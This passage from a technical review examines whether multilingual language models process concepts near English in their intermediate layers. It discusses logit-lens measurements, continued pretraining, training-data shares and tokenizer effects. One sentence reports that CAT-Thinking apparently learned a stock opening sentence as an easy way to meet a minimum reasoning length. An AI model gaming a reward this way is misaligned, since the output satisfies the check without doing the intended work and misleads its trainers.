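The prompts may also put models like Claire at a disadvantage, because the model must infer the task from a few completed examples. Elhady and colleagues saw this kind of ability collapse when they left English out of continued pretraining. If continued pretraining damaged this ability in Claire, low French probabilities could partly reflect a failure to infer the task. The published comparison doesn't separate this explanation from an English anchor.

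*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* reports a very different result for Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller Chinese adaptation of Llama-2. When the model translated from English to Chinese, Chinese led in most layers, whereas English had led in Llama 3.1. By this test alone, the adaptation would seem to have replaced the English anchor.

However, Chinese was the target language, so the test can't show whether Chinese is the anchor or the model settles on its output language early. Translation from French to Russian would be more informative. The model's developers had also added about 20,000 tokens to its vocabulary and trained it on millions of Chinese instructions, so continued pretraining wasn't the only change.

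The result is still hard to reconcile with Zhong and colleagues' finding that ChineseLLaMA2-13B behaved much like Swallow, with English and Chinese both present. The two studies used different model sizes and scored words differently. The Aya-23 study ignored probabilities below 0.1, which can make the leading language look more dominant. If three English synonyms have probabilities of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07 and a Chinese word has 0.2, English totals 0.24 without the cut-off and zero with it, while Chinese stays at 0.2.

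The Aya-23 study says that the developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA. In Elhady and colleagues' Basque experiment, LoRA changed the parameters even less than full training with English did. It would be surprising if the method that changes the parameters least replaced an anchor most completely, which is another reason to want a test that doesn't involve Chinese output.

### Following a model during adaptation

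Comparing a model only before and after adaptation doesn't show how the change happened. Developers can track the change by saving checkpoints during training and measuring each one. OpenSeal may look like a good subject for this because Nguyen and colleagues plan to publish its training data, code and weights.

But its data mixture can't separate total share from recent share. OLMo 2 had already been trained on four trillion tokens. The final OpenSeal recipe added 34.7 billion, a quarter of them old English data. The rest were sentences paired with their translations, containing 17.2 billion tokens in the ten new languages and 8.8 billion in English. English therefore made up

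(8.7 + 8.8) / 34.7 = 50%

of the last stage, while Chinese, with 2.5 billion tokens, made up about 7%. Spreading an adaptation over ten languages left English the most common language by either count. Checkpoints from an adaptation with 90% Chinese text would be a real test.

Sentence pairs might also reinforce English, since each one links another language to an English sentence. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Mistral-7B on Swahili and Hindi data with English as the target, then applied the logit lens to tasks in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. English became more prominent in the intermediate layers, and the correct answers became more probable. Although this was a short fine-tuning run rather than continued pretraining, it shows that adding text in other languages doesn't necessarily weaken an English anchor, and that the language the model learns to produce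 may matter.

Checkpoint results can depend on how the leading language is measured. Bayazit and colleagues followed OLMo through its original training with two methods. One method used the tokens that a hidden state predicts, and it showed a leading language settling after about the first 20–30% of training. The other used the hidden state's position among the hidden states of known languages, and it showed a leading language that was already clear and stable at the earliest checkpoint. Two studies could therefore date the same change quite differently if each used a different one of these methods.

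### Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking

The name Swallow now also covers models that have nothing to do with Llama-2. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) compared three models with 8 billion parameters, each built on the one before:

- Qwen-3-8B is Alibaba's model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.
- Qwen-3-Swallow-8B starts from Qwen-3-8B. Swallow LLM (2026), the project behind it, describes three stages of further training: continued pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.
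- CAT-Thinking starts from the finished Qwen-3-Swallow-8B. Jinnai fine-tuned it on reasoning translated into Japanese and then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning in Japanese.

The continued pretraining data included much besides Japanese. Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow 32B RL v0.2*, which describes a larger model in the same family, lists Japanese, English, mathematics and code among that model's 209.7 billion tokens.

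Jinnai applied the logit lens just before each model wrote the first token of its reasoning. The prompts were science questions in English and Japanese, competition mathematics and programming tasks. On the English science questions, Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. These two models had similar curves through most of the network and separated in the last few layers, where Swallow shifted to English and CAT-Thinking shifted away from it. Jinnai doesn't give layer numbers for these shifts.

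The differences between CAT-Thinking and Swallow show how late they separate. A positive difference means CAT-Thinking preferred English less than Swallow did, on a scale where about 1 means almost none of the preference is for English.

| Task | 40–70% of the way through the layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions in English | −0.10 | +0.44 |
| Science questions in Japanese | −0.05 | +0.57 |
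| Competition mathematics | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| Programming | +0.03 | +0.55 |

At the final layer, CAT-Thinking scored about 1 on every task and Swallow scored between 0 and 0.16. These scores largely reflect the language each model writes in. CAT-Thinking reasoned in Japanese on every test, while Swallow mostly reasoned in English when the question was in English.

Jinnai cautions that the method can't distinguish Japanese tokens from Chinese ones, because the two languages share so many characters, and therefore reports only English against non-English. This limitation matters a great deal for a model based on Qwen. Jinnai inspected the tokens by hand for one science question, and CAT-Thinking's seemed mostly Japanese from the early layers, while Qwen-3's and Swallow's included many Chinese ones. The similar scores in the middle layers could therefore hide a change from Chinese to Japanese,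 or they could mean that little changed there.

The measured position is also a problem. Qwen-3's sample reasoning starts with "Okay", and CAT-Thinking began its reasoning 84.8% of the time with a stock sentence asking whether it was allowed to solve the problem. Jinnai suspects that CAT-Thinking learned this sentence as an easy way to meet a minimum length. The lens results therefore often reflect how a model produces a stock opening, which may not show the language in which it represents a physics problem.

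Still, continued pretraining seems to have changed more than is visible in the final layers. When Jinnai tried to train Qwen-3-8B directly to reason in Japanese, only 6 of 192 samples contained Japanese after 15,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The version based on Swallow reached 100% within a few hundred steps. Swallow had also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the difference can't be attributed to continued pretraining alone. The difference may also reflect a better command of Japanese rather than a different anchor.

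### Which changes the evidence can tell apart

Further training could replace the English anchor, add a second one, or leave the middle layers alone and change only how the last layers produce words. The difference should show on prompts that involve neither English nor the new language, such as French-to-Chinese translation for Swallow. If Japanese had replaced English as the anchor, Swallow's middle layers would produce Japanese and little English. If Japanese had become a second anchor, they would produce both. If only the last layers had changed, the middle layers would look like Llama-2's.

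Llama-2 and Swallow are the only before-and-after pair here with results from such prompts. The explanation that best fits those results is that Japanese became a second, weaker anchor. English remained ahead, which counts against replacement, and Japanese appeared in layers where Llama-2 had almost none, which counts against a change confined to the last layers. The step from Qwen-3-Swallow to CAT-Thinking looks more like a late change, but it came from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the results for the middle layers are ambiguous. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B is the best candidate for replacement, but its test had Chinese as the target language.

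Even the Swallow result may partly reflect changes in the unembedding matrix, which continued pretraining updates along with the hidden states. The toy model from the beginning can show this, with "cat" in place of "flower". The hidden state for the concept is (1, −0.5, 0) and the row for "cat" is (1, −1, 0), so "cat" scores 1.5. Suppose the developers add a token for 猫 whose row starts out as (0, 1, 0), because its old byte tokens carried no information about cats. It scores −0.5 until training moves the row to (1, 1, 0), which raises the score to 0.5. The logit lens now shows some Japanese beside English, although the hidden state hasn't moved.

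Researchers could check for this by applying Swallow-13B's unembedding matrix to Llama-2-13B's hidden states, which have the same dimension as Swallow's. If Japanese appeared there too, much of the apparent second anchor would come from the new matrix. If it didn't, further training must have changed the hidden states. This test works only if the two models' hidden states remain similar enough for Swallow's matrix to decode Llama-2's.

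## How the anchor varies with a language's share of the training data

Further training changes the language mixture only after English has become the model's anchor. To isolate the effect of a language's share, researchers would need to train several models from scratch that differ only in how much of each language their training data contains. Harrasse and colleagues did this on a small scale, but their main measurement doesn't identify an anchor.

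### Nine small models in five languages

Harrasse and colleagues trained eight models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters each, and were trained on web text. The other four had 4 layers and about 69 million parameters each, and were trained on simple stories translated into all five languages. In each group, English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the data, and the other languages split the rest equally, so each had from 2.5% to 20%. A ninth model, with 12 layers, was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

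The tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages so that it wouldn't favour English. English's share of the model's training data could then rise without English also gaining vocabulary, whereas in commercial models the two usually rise together. The tokenizer still split Arabic words into more pieces than English ones.

The 12-layer models were each trained on about 3.55 billion tokens. When English made up 90% of the data, each of the other languages had about 89 million tokens, or 2.5%. Chinese had a far smaller share of Llama-2's training data (0.13%) but about thirty times as much text.

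To find out what each layer computes, Harrasse and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. This is a second network that imitates part of what the layers do, using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to words about sport or to French text in general. They stopped training the transcoders once the features explained more than 70% of the variation in the layers' output, so the analysis may miss a sizeable part of the computation.

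They then scored how multilingual each feature is. If p_l is the fraction of a feature's active text snippets that are in language *l*, the score is the entropy of these fractions, divided by its maximum for five languages:

H = −Σ_l p_l log p_l / log 5

Take a feature with 60% of its activity in English and 10% in each of the other four languages. Its score is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1) / ln 5 = (0.306 + 0.921) / 1.609 = 0.76

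A few other cases help to interpret that number:

| Where the feature is active | Score |
|---|---|
| One language only | 0 |
| Two languages equally | 0.43 |
| 60% in one language, 10% in each of the others | 0.76 |
| All five languages equally | 1 |

A score of 0.76 sounds very multilingual, but this feature is six times as common in one language as in any other.

Harrasse and colleagues averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often. In the 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. They call this pattern U-shaped, but it is an inverted U. It held at all four English shares and in the model without English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, had a similar curve except for a jump in the last layer. The 4-layer models had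 roughly the same score throughout, so a network may need a certain depth before its middle layers become distinct.

### What the entropy score can't detect

From these results, Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is "a fundamental architectural property" and doesn't depend on English being dominant. The model trained without English is good evidence that English dominance isn't necessary. Since its four languages had equal shares, it also shows that a shared space doesn't need any dominant language. Calling the property architectural goes further than the evidence, because they trained only one type of network and the shallow version didn't show the pattern. The training texts may also contribute to the shared space, because web pages in every language describe much the same world.

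None of this shows which language the space is closest to. Entropy doesn't depend on which language dominates a feature, so a mostly English feature and a mostly Arabic one can both score 0.76. Two models whose middle layers favoured different languages could therefore produce identical curves.

Scoring each language separately wouldn't solve the problem either. The measurement records which texts activate a feature, whereas an anchor depends on which output tokens the hidden state favours. In the toy model, a shared state of (1, 0, 0) meant no anchor and (1, −0.5, 0) meant an English one. A feature that detects either state in texts from all five languages scores 1, so the stable curves are compatible with both an anchor that strengthens as English's share rises and no anchor.

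In an appendix, Harrasse and colleagues report that the overlap of features specific to the other four languages with English-specific features rises from about 77% in the even mixture to 84% at 90% English. They call a feature specific to a language if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of its active snippets are in that language. They interpret the increase as convergence towards English.

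These numbers don't fit the definition. A feature can count as both Arabic and English only if exactly half of its snippets are in each language, so the overlap should be close to zero. The published figures must come from some other calculation, and the seven-point rise is hard to use as evidence until someone explains what it was.

Harrasse and colleagues also found that a dominant language has fewer very common features of its own than other languages do. They suggest that English is the default output, so the model needs less of a signal to produce it. A default output language is closer to an anchor, but these features are mostly in the final layers, where they control the output language. When they switched off one language's features there and added another's, words in the second language became much more likely.

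In one of their case studies, a language's share of the training data does affect the middle of the network. The prompt asks for the opposite of "men". When the prompt is in English, the models use a group of features that connects men and women. In the model trained on 90% English, this group was missing for the Arabic prompt, and the model answered incorrectly. Artificially adding the missing features corrected the answer. The group appeared for Arabic once English made up 50% or less of the training mixture.

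Between the 70% and 50% mixtures, Arabic's share rose from 7.5% (about 266 million tokens) to 12.5% (about 444 million). Somewhere in that range, Arabic apparently began to share a feature with English. This is a sort of threshold for joining the shared space rather than for anchoring it, and the evidence comes from a single prompt.

Researchers could test this directly by giving each of the released 12-layer models ordinary Chinese or Arabic text, applying the logit lens at layers 5 and 6, and estimating how much probability goes to each language, as Wu and colleagues did for Baichuan-2. If a language's share of the training data determines the anchor, English should receive more probability as its share rises from 20% to 90%. Harrasse and colleagues already applied the unembedding matrix to individual features, but they did so to study how fine-tuned models assemble words. The test could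 fail if the logit lens produces no readable output in such small networks.

### Two copies of English in different ratios

In the cloned-language experiments by Schäfer and colleagues, only its share of the training data can make one copy of English more important than the other. The average similarity between each token and its twin in the other copy increased steadily as the split of data between the copies became more uneven, with no sign of a sudden jump.

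They express the practical benefit as token efficiency. This is the number of tokens that a model trained on one clone alone would need to reach the mixed model's perplexity, divided by the number of tokens the mixed model actually saw in that clone. A value below 1 means that the other clone did more harm than good. Their results for mixtures of two and ten clones, all with 1.2 billion tokens in total, were:

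| Mixture | Most common clone | Each other clone | Perplexity in the other clones | Their token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clones, even | 50% | 50% | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| Two clones, uneven | 90% | 10% | 32.8 | 2.08 |
| Ten clones, even | 10% | 10% | 35.7 | 1.67 |
| Ten clones, one dominant | 50% | 5.6% | 33.4 | 3.56 |

Each rare clone had 67 million tokens in the last row and 120 million in the row above, yet the model predicted it better in the last row. Replacing some of a language's own text with text in a dominant language helped the model predict that language.

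A language's lead over the others seems to matter, not just its absolute share. One clone has half of the data in both the first and last rows of the table. The clones interfere with each other in the first row, where it has no lead, but the rare clones benefit greatly in the last, where it has nine times as much text as any other clone. However, the number of clones also differs between the two rows, and ten clones already help each other in an even mixture.

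Doubling the training data strengthened the effect. The rare clone's efficiency at 90/10 rose above 3, while efficiency at the even split fell to 0.73. After 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 model was better in both clones than the evenly trained one. A model with about 300 million parameters showed the same advantage on the standard amount of data.

This result may not extend to modern models, which train on trillions of tokens, because real languages behaved differently. The benefit to French in the 90/10 mixture disappeared with longer training, whereas a larger model almost doubled the token efficiency of French. Model size and training time therefore had opposite effects, and commercial models have far more of both.

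In the runs with real languages, a model trained on 90% French and 10% English reached a perplexity of 39.5 in English, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that English text alone. The token efficiency was 1.33, slightly higher than the 1.27 for French in the opposite mixture. French helped English at least as much as English helped French, so English was not inherently more helpful, as we would expect if share is what matters. However, these figures measure how well the model predicts text, so they are not direct evidence about its hidden states.

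### Changing the ratio during training

When Schäfer and colleagues swapped a 90/10 ratio halfway through, each clone ended up with half of the tokens. Longer versions of that experiment give a clearer result:

| Total tokens | Constant even split, either clone | Swapped ratio, clone that dominated first | Swapped ratio, clone that dominated last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 26.1 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
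| 2.4 billion | 23.3 | 22.8 | 20.4 |
| 3.6 billion | 22.2 | 21.5 | 19.3 |

(Lower perplexity is better.)

The swapped ratio gave better results than the constant one in both clones from 2.4 billion tokens on, though the total shares were the same. The most likely reason is that the model began sharing features while one clone was dominant and kept sharing them after the other became dominant. If so, two models with identical total shares can be organized quite differently internally.

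This experiment could show whether an anchor moves, but Schäfer and colleagues didn't test that. If total share determines the anchor, there should be none at the end, because the clones are tied. If recent share determines it, the second clone should take over. The clone that dominated first could also remain the anchor, because the model built its features around it. The test would probably be harder with real languages, since the same schedule made the models' predictions worse in both English and French.

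*On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) has a similar design with real languages. It covers 16 models with 124 million parameters, each trained on English and one of Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. Every model trained on only one language for the first 64,000 steps, then on either the other language alone or an even mix of both for the next 64,000. Each version was run in both language orders.

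When the second half of training contains only the other language, both orders end with a 50/50 split overall, so any difference in the anchor would come from the order. When the second half is mixed, the first language ends with 75% of the total, but the tokenizer also changes, because the researchers built each tokenizer with the same language proportions as the training data. They designed the models to test for shared grammar rather than an anchor, by studying whether a grammatical construction in one language makes the same construction more likely in the other.

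Instruction tuning, in which developers teach a trained model to follow requests, is a more common way to change the ratio late in training. The data is often less multilingual than the original text. Bayazit and colleagues expected tuning to push models towards English, but they found only modest differences between the original and tuned versions, and no consistent shift. This fits the idea that a short final stage has little effect compared with the training before it.

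Training a model on a second language can change how it represents English, even when the amount of English stays the same. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on the same English documents for the same number of steps and also on a second language. With each of eight added languages, the difference in how the two kinds of model represented English was larger than the typical difference between English-only models with different random starting points, although some of the estimates were imprecise. The study didn't vary the ratio of English to the second language, so it doesn't show whether more of the second language would have had a larger effect.

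### English words in four released models

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* tests larger models, which are closer to what people use, but provides much less evidence on the effect of a language's training share. Gemma-2, Mixtral, Llama-3.1 and Aya-23 continued prompts in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, each producing 720 sentences per language. Averaged over the four languages, the models ranked in the same order as for Mandarin alone, with English most common in Gemma-2's intermediate layers and least common in Aya-23's.

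The paper doesn't give each language's share of the training data. The closest published figure is for Llama 3.1, where *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* reports that about 8% of the training tokens are multilingual. The other 92% includes code, so it isn't all English prose. Only one of the four models has even an approximate figure, so English in the middle layers can't be plotted against English in the training data.

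A comparison within Llama-3.1-70B avoids differences between models:

| Language of the text | Among the model's listed training languages | Words with an English equivalent in the intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| German | yes | 58% |
| French | yes | 57% |
| Mandarin | no | 55% |
| Dutch | no | 51% |

German and French have slightly higher percentages than Mandarin and Dutch, but they should have lower ones if having more text of its own made a language less dependent on English. Words spelled the same in English and the other language, such as Dutch *water*, count as English, so the true figure for Dutch may be lower still. These results fit better with the idea that English's position in the mixture matters, since that is the same in all four rows. But a language's presence on a list of supported languages is only a rough guide to its share of the training data.

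Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23. When Llama-3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but it showed no English word before *du* or *le*.

The method may explain part of this, because *du* means "of the" and has no single English equivalent to look for. However, Harrasse and colleagues found a similar division with their transcoders. Their models used mostly language-specific features to predict prepositions and articles in every mixture, but used shared features for nouns such as the names of the seasons. An anchor may therefore apply mainly to content words. Most other studies tested nouns, so they could overstate how much of a model's processing passes near English.

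The mix of content and function words also affects the totals. Suppose English appears for 80% of content words and 10% of function words. The total would be 45% for a text that is half function words and 59% for a text with 30% function words. Mandarin has no articles, so differences of a few points between languages could come from grammar alone.

Another limitation is that the researchers tested only for English. The test wouldn't detect a Mandarin word passing through Japanese or French. The order of the four models therefore shows how visible English is in each, but not whether some other language is more visible.

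They also tested whether English affects what the models write. For each language, they computed the difference between hidden states for sentences with and without a certain topic, then added this difference to the model's hidden states as it wrote. They counted a success when the target word appeared in coherent text. Differences computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were both in another language.

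The researchers argue that a neutral space would respond equally well to every language. That is reasonable, but a model trained mostly on English may instead represent topics more precisely in English, which would make the English differences less noisy. English's large share of the training data would then explain the result even if no language anchored the intermediate layers.

Their experiment with capital cities is less open to this objection. They blended the hidden states for the same question in two languages, gradually moving from one to the other. The answers stayed about as accurate as in the two original languages, but Llama-3.1 was more likely to answer in English than in German. English therefore looks like a default, though this result concerns the language of the answer rather than the words near the middle layers.

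### Size, ability and similarity between languages

Size doesn't explain the order of the four models in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* very well. Gemma-2 and Aya-23 are the closest in size, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but differ most in their use of English. Mixtral has more total parameters than Llama-3.1-70B and is smaller only if one counts just the parameters it uses for each token.

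Vocabulary doesn't explain the order either. Gemma-2 needs slightly fewer tokens per Mandarin word than Aya-23 on the study's word list (1.41 versus 1.47), yet it produced far more English.

A model's general ability is a more serious alternative explanation. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divided neurons into those active for several languages and those active for only one. As models developed, the shared neurons became more numerous and more important, and the exclusive ones lost influence. Disabling a very small set of shared neurons damaged performance in every language. On this account, English should fade from the middle layers as models improve and their concepts become more abstract, whatever its share of the training data.

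Better models have often seen more non-English text too, so comparing successive releases can't easily separate the effect of ability from that of training share. A single training run with a constant language mixture could help separate them. If English became a weaker anchor during that run, its share couldn't be the cause, though the cause might still be the growing amount of text in other languages rather than ability. Multilingual ability alone also didn't account for the layer patterns that Bayazit and colleagues measured.

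Similarity between languages may also matter. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines mGPT, a multilingual model whose training data is public. The researchers changed the model's grammatical representations and measured how well they transferred between languages. They expected transfer to run mainly from common languages to rare ones.

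The number of documents in a language correlated with how much it transferred to others, but only weakly for two of the three grammatical phenomena. Some languages were hubs, with a lot of transfer both to and from other languages. These hubs all resembled the other languages in the study. For grammar, a central position seems to depend more on similarity to other languages than on share of the training data. This may not hold for nouns and verbs, where the English effect is strongest, and a hub for transfer isn't the same as an anchor.

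*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* makes a similar argument from neurons. In all three of its models, including one adapted to Chinese, French sentences containing some words from another language shared more neurons with each other than similarly mixed Chinese sentences did. The researchers attribute this to script and relatedness rather than training data. But the five languages they mixed in included English, Spanish and Italian, which gives French an advantage. The differences were also tiny, between 0.004 and 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

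### Is there a threshold?

None of these experiments produces a curve of anchor strength against training share. The closest is the word test in which English was prominent in Llama-2, with about 90% English, and faint in Apertus, with about 60%. Two points are compatible with almost any shape. Set English's strength to 0 in Apertus and 1 in Llama-2, and compare a straight line with a sudden switch at 75%:

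| English share | Straight line | Switch at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Only models between the two extremes could tell these apart, and they would have to be similar in other respects.

LLM-jp, with about 46% English, adds little to the comparison because its Japanese share is slightly larger than its English share. The 40% of Apertus's training data that isn't English covers more than 1,800 languages, so English probably has a very large lead over the next language. If a large lead were enough to create an anchor, as the experiment with ten clones might suggest, Apertus should have a strong English anchor, but it doesn't appear to. Either the lead matters less in real languages, or the amount of non-English text, which is far larger than in Llama-2, offsets it.

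*Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Basirat, 2025) compared languages that had some text in the training data of BLOOM and mGPT with languages that had none. It used translations of the same 1,000 sentences in 21 languages and measured how easily the language could be identified from the models' hidden states. Identification was considerably easier for the languages the models had trained on. Neither model depended strongly on a dominant language.

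So a language's first appearance in the data seems to make it more distinct, as well as drawing it closer to the others. This is compatible with the shared middle layers that Harrasse and colleagues found, since in the toy model the first number can be the same for every language while the second still identifies each one. A language's share of the training data could therefore have separate effects on how clearly a model marks that language and on which language's words lie nearest to the model's concepts.

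The models that Foroutan and colleagues trained may be the best available for measuring how the anchor varies with a language's share of the training data. They cover English shares from 0% to 100% at two sizes (1.1 and 3 billion parameters), and the two training set-ups give the other languages different amounts of text at the same English share. If share alone determines the anchor, the logit lens should show equally strong English in both set-ups at a given share. If the amount of other text also matters, English should be weaker in the set-up with more text in other languages.

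## How the tokenizer affects which language appears

A developer who adds text in a language usually also gives that language more of the vocabulary, so most comparisons between models vary the tokenizer along with the training data. The tokenizer could matter in two ways. It could change what a model learns, because a word that arrives in fragments takes more work to process than one that arrives whole. Or it could leave the hidden states alone and change only what a decoding-based probe can detect. (Such a probe identifies the latent language from the tokens that a hidden state predicts.)

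If the tokenizer affects only the measurement, scoring the same hidden states differently should remove the effect. If the tokenizer changes what the model learns, rescoring won't remove the effect, and researchers need a second model with a different tokenizer to measure it.

### Words without a token of their own

The logit lens gives probabilities for individual tokens, so it gives no single probability for a word like 猫 (cat), which Llama-2's tokenizer splits into three byte tokens.

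The simplest solution is to test only words that are a single token in both languages. But tokenizers generally reserve whole tokens for frequent strings, so this selects a language's commonest words. The lists that Wendler and colleagues used for Llama-2 show how few words would be left:

| Language | Words tested | Words with their own token |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 (100%) |
| French | 56 | 31 (55%) |
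| German | 104 | 45 (43%) |
| Russian | 115 | 15 (13%) |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 (1%) |

Chinese reaches 100% only because the researchers started by searching for single-token words. With only such words, the Russian test would have had 15 words and the Estonian test one. The model would also have seen these words very often, and it may depend on English least for such words. The Chinese words in the *fleur* prompt are also all one character long, while many Chinese words have two or more.

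### Scoring a word that takes several tokens

Suppose that at some layer the English word is one token with a probability of 0.5. The word in the other language takes three tokens, and the lens gives each of them 0.5 when its turn comes. Multiplying them gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

English now looks four times as probable, although the two words were tied at the first token, where the model chooses between them.

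Bayazit and colleagues list three ways researchers have turned lens probabilities into a score for a language. One, used by Wendler and colleagues, is to add up the probabilities of all tokens that can begin the word. This score uses only the first token, so the word's length doesn't matter and the example stays a tie at 0.5 each.

The weakness of this method is that a short token can begin many words. The token "f" counts towards "flower" even if the model is about to write "fish". For Chinese and Russian, Wendler and colleagues also counted the first byte of the word's first character, which is even less specific. About 4,000 other characters share the first byte of 花, and every letter of the Russian alphabet starts with one of two bytes. A hidden state that favoured Russian in general, but no particular word, could therefore raise the score of the correct Russian word. This effect favours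 languages with few tokens of their own, but only if the model gives the byte tokens much probability.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a word, as Zhong and colleagues did, identifies the word properly but penalizes words with more tokens. The penalty is smaller when the later tokens are more predictable. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a model that writes one byte at a time, and found that the second and third bytes of a Chinese character were almost certain once the first was known. If those two bytes have a probability of 0.95 each, a character whose first byte has a probability of 0.5 still scores about 0.45. But intermediate layers may assign the later bytes much lower probabilities than the final layer does.

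Taking the cube root of a three-token product would restore the tie in the first example, since the cube root of 0.125 is 0.5. But it would also make some unlikely words look about as strong as likely ones. For example, a word whose tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95 has a product of 0.09 but a cube root of 0.45.

The product also has a less obvious flaw. When the lens gives the second probability, the model's input already includes the word's first token, which strongly hints at the language. Only the first of the three factors in the example describes the hidden state at the end of the original prompt.

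*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) also feeds earlier tokens back in, but uses the results to rank possible answers within one language at a time. This avoids comparing a one-token English word with a three-token Swahili one. The ranking shows whether a layer favours the right answer in each language, not which language the layer is closest to.

The remaining approach is to decode some text from a layer and label it with a language identification program. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* uses this approach on LLM-jp-3. *LinguaMap* (2026) takes the most probable token at every position of a generated answer, joins the fragments into words, and runs the program on those words. The paper argues that whole words give a more stable signal than fragments. That seems right, since a fragment such as "an" could come from several languages. Counting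 words also avoids counting a three-token word three times.

But the model may never have represented a word assembled this way. At each position, the layer predicts what follows the text the model actually wrote, not what the layer predicted one position earlier. If the model writes *fleur* in two pieces, an intermediate layer might predict "flow" at the first position and the French ending "eur" at the second, and joining them gives "floweur". The method also uses only the most probable token and doesn't check whether the words are related to the answer.

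These choices can reverse a result. Here is the earlier example again, with the English word lowered slightly to 0.45:

| Scoring method | English word | Three-token word | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens that can begin the word | 0.45 | 0.5 | the other language |
| Product over the whole word | 0.45 | 0.125 | English |
| Label of the most probable token | ignored | counted in full | the other language, if the program recognizes the fragment |

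### Words that begin alike

Chinese and Japanese share some written words, such as 花 (flower), 雪 (snow) and 山 (mountain), and computers store each as the same character in both languages. This didn't matter when Wendler and colleagues compared Chinese with English in Llama-2. But with the same word list, they couldn't have distinguished a Japanese anchor from Chinese output in a model such as LLM-jp.

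For pairs that share only their first character, such as Japanese 原則 and Chinese 原则 (principle), multiplying token probabilities works better than counting first tokens. Suppose the tokenizer splits both words into characters, and the lens gives 原 a probability of 0.9, then gives Chinese 则 0.8 and Japanese 則 0.05. Counting first tokens scores both words at 0.9. The products are 0.72 for Chinese and 0.045 for Japanese, so the shared character has little effect on the comparison as long as the layer can distinguish the second characters.

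Japanese and Chinese are easier to tell apart in longer text. Jinnai checked which language his models reasoned in by looking for hiragana, characters that only Japanese uses. This check doesn't work for the logit lens, because many Japanese nouns are written in characters borrowed from Chinese, so a single token from the lens often contains no hiragana.

Related words in European languages often begin with the same tokens. If a tokenizer splits "photograph" into "photo" and "graph", and the French *photographier* into "photo", "graph" and "ier", then counting first tokens can't separate the two words. Multiplying the probabilities of each word's tokens doesn't help either, because the French product is the English product times the probability of "ier". The French score can therefore never be higher than the English score, even when the model predicts the French word with certainty.

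Dropping such words, as Wendler and colleagues did, is the safest option, but it changes what the test covers. They started with 132 English words for the repetition and cloze tasks and kept 115 in Russian, 104 in German and 56 in French. They dropped some words because of faulty translations, but the French number is presumably also low because English has taken so many words from French. Their French results therefore describe words that look unlike English. It is unknown whether the model passes through English more or less often for the others.

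### Romanized words in the intermediate layers

Latin letters in the intermediate layers can spell words from languages other than English. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2-7B to translate the French *porte* (door) into Hindi. Between layers 20 and 29, the lens intermittently returned fragments of *darwaza*, the Hindi word in Latin letters, before it returned Hindi script. They call this latent romanization.

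To measure the effect, they wrote each expected answer in Latin letters and listed the tokens that could form part of it. They then checked whether any of these tokens had a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers. Of the seven languages they tested this way, Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian showed the effect and Chinese did not. The main results are from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2.

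Romanized tokens were rare at the start of a word and more common at the end. In most languages, they appeared in 0 to 1% of cases at a given layer for the first token of the answer and 0 to 20% for the last. Only the whole word or its beginnings counted as a match for the first token, and only the whole word or its endings for the last, so the difference probably isn't due to a looser test for the last token. Still, a very short ending could match by chance.

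Because of this pattern, romanization should hardly affect tests that read only the first token of an answer, like those of Wendler and colleagues. It is a bigger problem for methods that label the language of decoded text, because "aza" contains no Hindi script and a program may well label it as English or another language written in Latin letters. Part of what looks like an English phase could then be Hindi.

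Saji and colleagues suggest that romanization may compensate for the high fertility of these languages. Chinese doesn't show the effect, which fits this explanation because common Chinese characters often have their own tokens. However, Saji and colleagues attribute the absence to the large amount of Chinese training text and to a script that doesn't spell out sounds. The models may also have learned romanization from text that people typed in Latin letters. And when a tokenizer splits a script into bytes, the lens can show little readable text in that script, so Latin fragments stand out. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a later study of how models choose a script, treats romanized fragments in the lens as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of a cause.

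Two further experiments by Saji and colleagues come close to changing the tokens while keeping everything else fixed. In the first, they had Gemma-2 translate French words into Malayalam and Tamil, once in the native script and once in Latin letters, so that the output tokens differed. The romanized answer appeared one or two layers earlier than the native-script one, but changing the tokens didn't remove the English phase. In both cases, English appeared from the middle layers until the last few.

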